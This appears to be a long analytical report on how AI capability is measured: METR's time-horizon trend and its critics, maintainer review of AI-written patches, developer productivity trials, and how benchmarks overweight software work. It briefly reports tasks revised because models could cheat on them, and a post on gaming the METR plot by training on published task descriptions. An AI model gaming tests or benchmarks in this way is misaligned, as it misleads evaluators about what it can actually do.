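In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/207), or about 3.4, per year.

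METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, generally because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The long-run trend stayed almost the same, but the recent trend became steeper. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, and so reflect a slightly different trend.

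In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, but Newsroom America reports that they remained weaker at work that calls for judgment.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
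| January 2026 revision, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 revision, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 revision, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The estimated yearly growth depends heavily on the choice of period. Shortening the doubling time from 131 days to 89 more than doubles the growth per year. The 89-day estimate is the least certain of the January figures because it is based on the fewest models.

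*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, estimated current growth at about tenfold per year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The November estimate is also tenfold, so there was no clear sign of a slowdown by then, although a trend line fitted to several years of models would show one only after a delay.

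People who follow the chart closely have been surprised too. In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, describes predictions for the whole year that looked much too conservative a month later. By April, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

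The choice of trend also changes forecasts. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected models to reach a milestone of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend held. That milestone is about 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach it around May 2028 if the doubling time is 207 days, or around September 2027 if it is 3.6 months. Both dates assume that the November tasks and the older ones measure the same thing.

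### Fourteen tasks

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, points out that that year's results were based on little data. The leading models' horizons in 2025 were mostly between one and four hours, and only 14 tasks in the original set fell in that range.

METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. The estimate was this low because the model solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. There were only six tasks in that range, and most were capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find hidden text. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models to hack. If so, that caution lowered an estimate that people read as a measure of general ability.

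A developer could also raise its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, since METR publishes a short description of each HCAST task. The post raises the concern that AI companies already train hard on cybersecurity and machine learning for their own reasons, and those subjects dominate this part of the scale. It does not accuse any company of deliberately training to raise its score.

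Its more technical objection is that the exponential trend might come from the logistic curve rather than from the models. Two analyses in the comments weakened this objection. A METR employee, speaking personally, fitted a different curve and still got exponential growth. The employee explained that METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale of length, and that models' raw scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter assumed no particular curve and looked for the task lengths at which each model's success rate was statistically indistinguishable from 50%. This gave wider margins of error but a similar trend.

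A third commenter analyzed the data without the SWAA questions. Each doubling of task length then lowered the average success rate by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 in the full data, but task length explained only about half of the variation in success, down from 83%. One of the paper's authors replied, correctly, that narrowing the range of lengths always reduces this share. Still, among tasks longer than a minute, human time predicts only loosely which ones a model will solve.

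Kwa agreed with much of the criticism, writing that people overstate how precise the measurements are and that METR means its error bars to be taken literally. The first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. With the larger task set, the interval narrowed to about 3 to 12 hours.

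### Why the trend survives better than the readings

Kwa responds that the paper was meant to estimate the slope of the long-run trend, not the horizon of any one model. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Even an error that grows with task length has a limited effect on the doubling time over the full range, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or roughly 13 doublings. If METR has overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two compared with the shortest, correcting this would remove one of the 13 doublings and change the doubling time by about 8%.

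Over a shorter period, the same error matters much more. On the revised scale, the horizon rose 5.3-fold between two models released in 2025, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If METR had overestimated how long the tasks at the upper end take people by a factor of two, the real increase would have been 2.7-fold. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with raising this concern. Most of the longer tasks have no human baseline, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

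In the revised set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other ratings are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of all 228 tasks had an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, and that people had typically made about four attempts at each task.

Estimated times can distort a trend, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. The engineers who reviewed that benchmark estimated how long each fix would take someone who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR had its contractors try four of the fixes rated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The estimates for longer fixes were more accurate. Underestimating the easy tasks made the older models' horizons too short, and the horizon on this benchmark appeared to double about every 70 days.

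*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger contractors had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, those tasks would look too short, and the doubling time could change as well.

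This evidence supports a long-run exponential trend on METR's tasks. It supports claims that progress sped up in a particular year much less strongly, because those claims depend on the part of the scale with the fewest tasks and the fewest measured times.

### Running out of long tasks

A horizon estimate is only as reliable as the data on tasks of about that length. To place a model at 20 hours, METR needs a fair number of tasks near 20 hours, some of which the model fails. When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures to fit the curve to, and one or two lucky successes can add hours to the estimate. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted its notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

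Longer tasks would solve this, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one. That would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. Many attempts would also fail, as more than half did on METR's longer tasks, and a failed attempt gives no completion time.

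METR estimated how long people would need for the much longer tasks in the November update. The 27-hour figure depends most on these tasks, so it relies on those estimates. The trend also becomes harder to compare with human performance as models improve. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

### Whether every doubling is equal

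Even if human times were measured perfectly, doubling them might not increase difficulty by the same amount everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how hard each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and comparing the estimates with the human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's version of the curve predicts success on unseen tasks better than METR's, though they do not dispute the exponential growth.

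In METR's recordings of its contractors, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks could therefore take quite different amounts of time even if the work itself is about equally difficult.

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* more broadly questioned what the y-axis means. By the commenter's figures, o3 scored 66% on METR's tasks, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%, while Opus 4.5's time horizon was about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. A chart of raw scores would have made the year's progress look disappointing. Gregory Lewis develops this point in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, arguing that benchmark scores may show which of two models is better without showing how much better.

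METR has reason to prefer hours to percentages, because a percentage depends on how many easy and hard tasks the builders included, whereas an hour of a person's work has a meaning outside the benchmark. But hours measure how long a task takes a person. When a model's horizon doubles, it succeeds half the time on tasks twice as long, but it isn't necessarily twice as able or useful.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

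A time horizon in hours measures how long a task would take a person, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time. An agent can also spend days on a task and still fail, so a long run does not imply a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

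A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5's original horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single two-hour job would therefore usually be one it could do reliably or one it could not do at all, and the person assigning the job would not know which.

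The time horizon also does not measure the share of jobs that AI can do, though people often share the chart as if it did. Transformer describes posts that imply or state that models may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that inference even for an eight-hour horizon, because its tasks cover little outside software and are tidier than most paid work. Kwa notes that even within software, the price of a freelance job in SWE-Lancer did not predict whether a model would succeed at it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work.

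A 50% horizon is also weak evidence of whether an AI is reliable enough for work that is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken, because broken tasks alone could keep every model below 99%. Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over. A better model may need help half as often but fail in more complicated ways, so that helping it takes longer each time.

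Very long horizons are also hard to define. Most projects that take people months involve collaboration, but every task in METR's set is self-contained. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the job with no feedback at all. METR's data could not distinguish between these two meanings.

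## Passing the tests and doing usable work

The tasks in SWE-bench and METR's collections were chosen partly because a program can grade them. This selection may leave out much of what software engineers do. Their code has to work, but colleagues also have to be able to read it, test it and change it years later, and automatic tests can check few of those requirements.

Holistic scoring can cover what tests miss. It uses a person's judgment or a detailed rubric to assess whether the work is usable as it stands. For open-source software, this usually means asking whether the project's maintainers would merge the change.

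### One function, graded twice

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two kinds of scoring on real requests from open-source projects. One request, from a large JavaScript library called stdlib, was for a function that cuts a section out of a text. JavaScript's built-in command can split an emoji, because one emoji often consists of several characters. The emoji of a family, for example, is made up of four people and three invisible joiners. The new function has to treat the whole family as one character.

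The function's original developer also wrote 26 test cases. Slicing "hello" from position 0 to position 3 must give "hel", and extracting the middle emoji from a tulip, a family and a pointing hand must give the complete family. METR gave the request to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the logic of the agent's function gives the right answer in both cases. Automatic scoring checks only whether the function returns the right answers in tests like these.

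The agent's function differs from the developer's in ways that don't affect the test results but that a reviewer would consider. It checks the type of every argument, which the developer's version does not. It also lists the position of every character boundary and then cuts the section out in one piece, while the developer's version copies the section one character at a time. A maintainer might want a rewrite to match the rest of the library. The maintainer would also expect documentation, tests for the new function and code in the project's usual format, and someone has to supply whatever is missing before the function can go into the library.

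### Eighteen requests from two projects

METR used 18 requests, 15 from stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. Each had taken maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the average was 1.3 hours. The agent never saw the tests, and METR excluded runs in which the agent found the original solution on GitHub. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

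METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand, looking for five kinds of fault. They judged none of them ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test.

| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
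| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Problems other than faults in the core function were about as common in the attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed. Four attempts are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds, a test score is a very poor measure of the rest of the work.

Although the agent scored zero, its work had some use. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four attempts that passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the average request. The estimates are rough and were made by people who don't maintain the projects. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards, whereas a script that one person uses for a week may need no documentation.

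The 38% pass rate is close to what the model's time horizon of about an hour would predict for requests of this length, so getting the code to work was no harder on these real requests than on METR's own tasks. The large drop appeared only when reviewers looked at everything besides whether the code worked.

### What maintainers would merge

METR's staff do not decide which changes these projects accept, so for a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and 265 of the patches had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers reviewed them on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch.

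Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR treated 68% as the highest score a model could reasonably reach, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% got an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers did the grading. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

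Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not fix the original problem, although they had passed tests meant to check that. The faults became less serious over time. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Opus 4 produced working solutions with poor code quality for many problems on which the older model had failed the tests. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models by this standard.

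The study was lenient in asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, but harsh in giving the models a single attempt, since human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The study therefore measures how far a benchmark score overstates the usable work that models produce in one attempt without feedback.

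METR also checked its assumption that the tests never reject a good patch. In a small sample, it found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem in 27. OpenAI's audit found many more such errors among the hardest problems. If such errors affected this sample, the true gap is somewhat smaller.

### A benchmark for mergeable code

Holistic scoring is slow, and it depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues had solutions to issues in one of METR's own repositories graded, different maintainers' scores correlated at 88% to 91%, while contractors' scores correlated at only 50% to 60%. The contractors also took more than twice as long per solution. Good grading therefore needs people who know the code, and any project has few of them.

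FrontierCode is meant to collect maintainers' judgement once and reuse it. Its maker, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task on problems from projects they maintain. They wrote a rubric for each task and marked some items as blocking. A solution that fails a blocking item scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the rubric items.

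FrontierCode's instructions deliberately leave things out. A task might mention a bug in one part of the code when the same bug also exists in a similar part nearby. A careful engineer would look for the second bug, so the rubric checks that both are fixed. Cognition contrasts this with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions list which features to ignore and require the new program to be at least 5,000 times faster than the old one.

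The top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%, and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to 17.7%. Scores fell partly because the grading is stricter and partly because the new tasks are larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code that the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle flaws in the merged code. The benchmark's standard is therefore sometimes higher than the one real projects apply, and a score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's work. Cognition, which decided what the benchmark would measure, also has a commercial interest in which abilities a coding benchmark rewards.

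Epoch AI has applied a similar standard to its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, though two had the highest scores on its index of AI capabilities.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

Benchmark tasks differ from ordinary work in more than how they are graded. Ordinary work can also be messy, with unclear goals, missing context, other people involved or no quick feedback. To test whether messiness matters, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 such factors and gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every factor present.

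Some factors concern the situation, such as an environment that changes while the agent is thinking, an early mistake that can't be undone, or an opponent who can exploit weak play. Others concern the goal, such as instructions that don't explain how the grader will weigh speed against accuracy, or an answer the agent can't easily check. One factor is whether the task requires a sensible guess about what the person wants. A request for a good small language model might specify only its accuracy, but a model that takes a minute to produce each word would be useless.

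The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Messier tasks were harder for AI than their length alone would predict, with success rates falling by about eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. But progress was similar on messier and cleaner tasks. Among tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

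This is useful evidence, but the messier tasks were messy only compared with other benchmark tasks, so it can't show whether progress was equally fast on work that would score 12 for messiness. The researchers also chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, so these factors may be less useful for predicting how later models perform.

It is also hard to guess what will make a task difficult for an AI. In one experiment, METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents and made it messier by giving the files meaningless names and no longer telling the agent which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 model succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact words in the instructions, found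 nothing, and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely.

### A newcomer's two hours

Most of METR's measurements of how long people take to complete tasks come from contractors, who lack the context of someone who works on a project every day. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the instructions leave out and most outside experts don't know. A maintainer may recognise a bug from a similar one last year, know which file to open, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

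Such knowledge helps explain why contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the issues from METR's own repository. The simplest issue for the maintainers was to add short comments to ten Python files. It took them less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes, and the AI models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. Contractors often had to find out what the project's tools were, while the models knew the tools but lost track of how the codebase fitted together.

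Suppose a model has a time horizon of two hours on the contractors' scale. If the ratios from these issues held elsewhere, the model would succeed half the time on jobs that take an insider 7 to 24 minutes. The insider's time is therefore the more relevant one for a manager deciding whether to give a job to an AI or to an experienced colleague.

Benchmarks taken from public projects can lose context in another way. OpenAI points out that people wrote the original issues for each other, often as part of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. So the issue, the merged code and the tests don't always describe the same task.

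### Timing developers with and without AI

Another approach is to skip the grading and measure whether AI saves developers time. METR tested this in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which the developers could use AI, and for those tasks most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

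The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). This surprised METR and other experts because the models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The comparison of scoring methods used requests from this trial, and METR suggested that the unfinished work around otherwise functional code partly explained the slowdown.

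That result applies to tools that are now well over a year old. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, but by February 2026 it concluded that the design no longer worked. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to developers' growing reluctance to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

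The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks likely to gain most from AI. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made this worse. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Tasks were also becoming difficult to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

The raw figures in METR (2026) still suggest some improvement. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, partly supports this. It found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, but it could not measure the tasks that developers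 never submitted.

Later estimates are higher but measure different things. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers typically reported that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The first trial is a good reason to doubt such reports, since its participants thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Value is also different from speed. A developer may use AI to build a tool in an hour that would have taken a week, but that doesn't save a week of work if nobody would have built the tool without AI.

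In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported a pilot that avoids the problem of developers choosing their own tasks. Every participant had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot can't show how much faster either model made participants than they would have been without it. METR also had to return to a task that is easy to score, since a program can measure a script's running time.

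Company records suggest that some of the saved time goes into code review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The maintainer study would lead one to expect this, because reviewers have more work to do if agents produce a lot of code that works but isn't ready to merge.

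### A discount or a slower trend

AI's ability to do usable work may be improving at the same rate as its test scores, but from a lower level, so the gap between them would stay roughly constant. Or it may be improving more slowly, in which case the gap will keep growing.

Kwa and colleagues show how much this matters for forecasts. From o1's time horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, they calculated that models would reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1. A true horizon half as long would delay that by 0.6 years, and a true doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. Even if the true horizon were a tenth as long, the delay would be only about two years at the original doubling time.

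The maintainer study provides what METR calls weak evidence for the slower trend. The models' scores rose by 9.6 percentage points less per year when maintainers did the grading, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, one of the three projects, the scores from maintainers rose faster.

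This result could also occur if maintainers accepted a constant share of passing patches. The share of problems on which the models passed the tests rose from about 32% to 66% in 15 months, or roughly 27 points a year. If maintainers had always accepted half of the passing patches, the share of problems with an accepted patch would have risen half as fast, about 14 points a year more slowly. The measured difference is smaller than that, so the study is not evidence that maintainers were accepting a falling share of passing patches.

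A better argument for a slower trend comes from how developers train their models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improves whatever a program can check, and it is harder to check code's quality than whether it works. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR suggests that the gap may close if AI models become good enough at judging quality that developers can use their judgments as rewards.

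The FrontierCode scores suggest the opposite. When FrontierCode moved to a more demanding version, Claude Opus 5.5 kept 83% of its score, while Kimi K3 kept only 40%. If stronger models lose less when the standard rises, the discount should shrink as models improve. However, this comparison is between different models at one point in time, and the tasks had also become larger.

A discount fits the evidence at least as well as a slower trend. But there is little evidence about the most recent models and messier work, which matter most now. The newest model in the maintainer study came out in September 2025, and no task in the messiness comparison scored above 8 out of 16.

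## How much of the economy software represents

Premise 2 in the case for software tasks is that software work is worth so much money that AI systems able to do it will have large economic effects. "Worth" could mean the wages that employers pay for software work, the share of AI use and revenue that comes from coding, or the value that software adds to other kinds of work. How much of the economy software represents depends heavily on which meaning is used.

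### What employers pay

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the number of jobs and the average pay in each occupation in May 2025. Multiplying the two gives the total pay in each occupation.

| Occupations | Jobs | Share of jobs | Average pay | Total pay | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 155.5 million | 100% | $69,770 | $10.8 trillion | 100% |
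| Computer and mathematical | 5.26 million | 3.4% | $120,080 | $632 billion | 5.8% |
| Software and web developers, programmers and testers | 2.15 million | 1.4% | $139,850 | $301 billion | 2.8% |
| Software developers alone | 1.69 million | 1.1% | $148,100 | $250 billion | 2.3% |
| Management | 11.13 million | 7.2% | $145,260 | $1.62 trillion | 14.9% |

The computer and mathematical group is much broader than software, since it also includes statisticians, actuaries and more than 700,000 people who help computer users with technical problems. But it excludes managers of computing departments, whom the Bureau counts under management. Including them would raise computing's share of pay to about 7%. The survey also leaves out some bonuses, and it doesn't cover self-employed people, including many freelance programmers.

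Even the narrowest of these figures, $250 billion a year in one country, is a lot of money, so premise 2 is true as stated. But the same is true of other work. Managers earn about as much as software developers on average, and their total pay is more than six times as high. Wages are therefore at least as good a reason to test AI on management as on software.

### What people use agents for

Software accounts for a far larger share of what people do with AI agents. The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reports an Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which software development made up nearly 50% of the tool calls agents made through the company's public API, which lets other companies' programs use its models. Other industries each accounted for a few percent.

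A tool call is a single action, such as opening a file or running a command. An agent fixing a bug may run the tests dozens of times, while one drafting a contract may need only a few actions, so software engineering could account for half of all tool calls but much less than half of all jobs. Its share of revenue could also be above or below half, because AI developers usually charge API customers by the amount of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens (words or word fragments) and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's figure also covers only its own API, and the company described the period as the "early days of agent adoption".

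Usage also depends on what agents can already do. If agents are good at code partly because developers trained them heavily on it, people will use them mostly for code, and the high usage is partly a result of the focus on software rather than an independent reason for it. Usage figures are still useful to a company choosing an agent, since it will probably want one for programming, but they are less useful for judging how much of the economy AI could affect.

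### Where benchmark builders put their effort

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, a March 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, is the most thorough comparison of benchmarks with the labour market. The researchers compared the tasks in 43 benchmarks with O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and activities in each occupation.

The researchers sampled 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks to classify. They drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches added almost no new occupations or skills, usually at around 300 tasks. This also limited the influence of three benchmarks that hold about two thirds of the full collection. GPT-5 then matched each sampled task to every relevant field of work and skill. When the researchers checked 90 examples by hand, the model and two human annotators agreed about 91% of the time on fields and 89% on skills.

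The results were concentrated in computing. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the counts from the study's chart: 8,622 examples for computer and mathematical work, and 3,186 for office and administrative support, which employs 18.2 million people. Computing's share was about 45% of the study's total of 19,179, which presumably counts a task more than once if it belongs to several fields.

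Several other fields had very few examples, although much of their work takes place on computers.

| Field | Share of benchmark examples | Share of work that is digital |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 1.4% | 88% |
| Legal | 0.3% | 70% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.7% | 71% |

The digital shares come from a version of Claude, which labelled each O\*NET task as digital or physical from a short description. They show how much of the work happens on a computer, not how much an agent could do. The 1.4% figure for management examples may be too low, because the chart shows 676 of them, which would be 3.5% of the total. But even 3.5% is only about half of management's share of jobs and a quarter of its share of pay.

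The imbalance extends to skills. Benchmark tasks mostly used two of the 41 skills in the study's classification, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which the researchers estimate represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Very few tasks involved dealing with other people, although most jobs do. The researchers also estimated how many steps a task could have before agents became unreliable. Even in software, success rates fell sharply as the number of steps grew.

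The researchers say that computing accounts for 7.6% of total US employment, and The Decoder reported in its headline that benchmarks ignore 92% of the labour market. The 7.6% figure is one of the study's most quoted, but it does not match the Bureau's table, which gives 3.4%. The study's chart shows 5.2 million computing workers, in agreement with the Bureau's count, so the difference must come from the total. For 5.2 million to be 7.6%, the total would have to be about 68 million jobs, less than half of those in the country. The researchers also calculated how much of the work in each occupation is digital, and they may have divided by digital work alone. That would be a sensible comparison for agents that work only on computers, but it would not be a share of total employment.

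The correction strengthens the study's main finding. Computing's share of the benchmark examples is about six times the original figure of 7.6%, but 13 times the corrected figure of 3.4%. It is also nearly eight times computing's share of pay.

Some of the concentration may come from how tasks are classified. The researchers note that building a music recommendation system could count as media because of its subject or as computing because it requires programming. But this ambiguity could hardly explain a gap as large as the one they found.

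The researchers conclude that convenience explains the focus on programming better than economic value does, because builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. Their data are strong evidence against economic value as the explanation, since builders who followed wages would have written many more management tasks. The evidence for convenience is less direct, because the study did not measure how hard each field's work is to grade. Builders may also choose programming because their customers buy coding agents or because, like METR, they want early warning of automated AI research.

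### Pricing software by the job

SWE-Lancer, the benchmark built from freelance jobs, ties its scores to economic value more directly than other coding benchmarks. Each job is listed with the price the client paid, from $50 for a small bug fix to $32,000 for a new feature, so a model's result can be stated in dollars earned as well as in tasks solved. In some tasks the model writes the code, and in others it acts as a manager and chooses between freelancers' proposals.

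People outside the field can interpret a dollar figure more easily than a percentage on an unfamiliar test. But Kwa noted that price did not predict success, so a model that solves 40% of the jobs should earn about 40% of the money, and the dollar figure adds little information beyond the success rate.

Price is a poor guide to difficulty. A client may pay extra because a bug is urgent or because few freelancers know the system. A job may also be expensive because it takes a person many hours of routine work, which an agent might finish quickly. Price reflects what the result was worth to one client at one time, so it is useful for estimating the effects of AI on a market but much less useful for measuring ability.

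OpenAI, which built SWE-Lancer, describes its later benchmark GDPval as the next step towards realistic and economically relevant tests.

### Choosing tasks by value

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around economic value. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it draws tasks from the occupations with the highest total pay among those where at least 60% of the work is digital. These 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, more than a quarter of all US wages.

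People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design. To score a model, experts in the occupation compare its deliverable with a human expert's without being told which is which. Some of these experts could probably guess, since the Grok model occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

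Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) instead built the *Remote Labor Index* from projects that freelancers had already sold. They bought this past work from the freelancers, mostly through Upwork, along with the clients' instructions and files. One project is to make a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Others involve architecture, animation, music or data analysis. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's.

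| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
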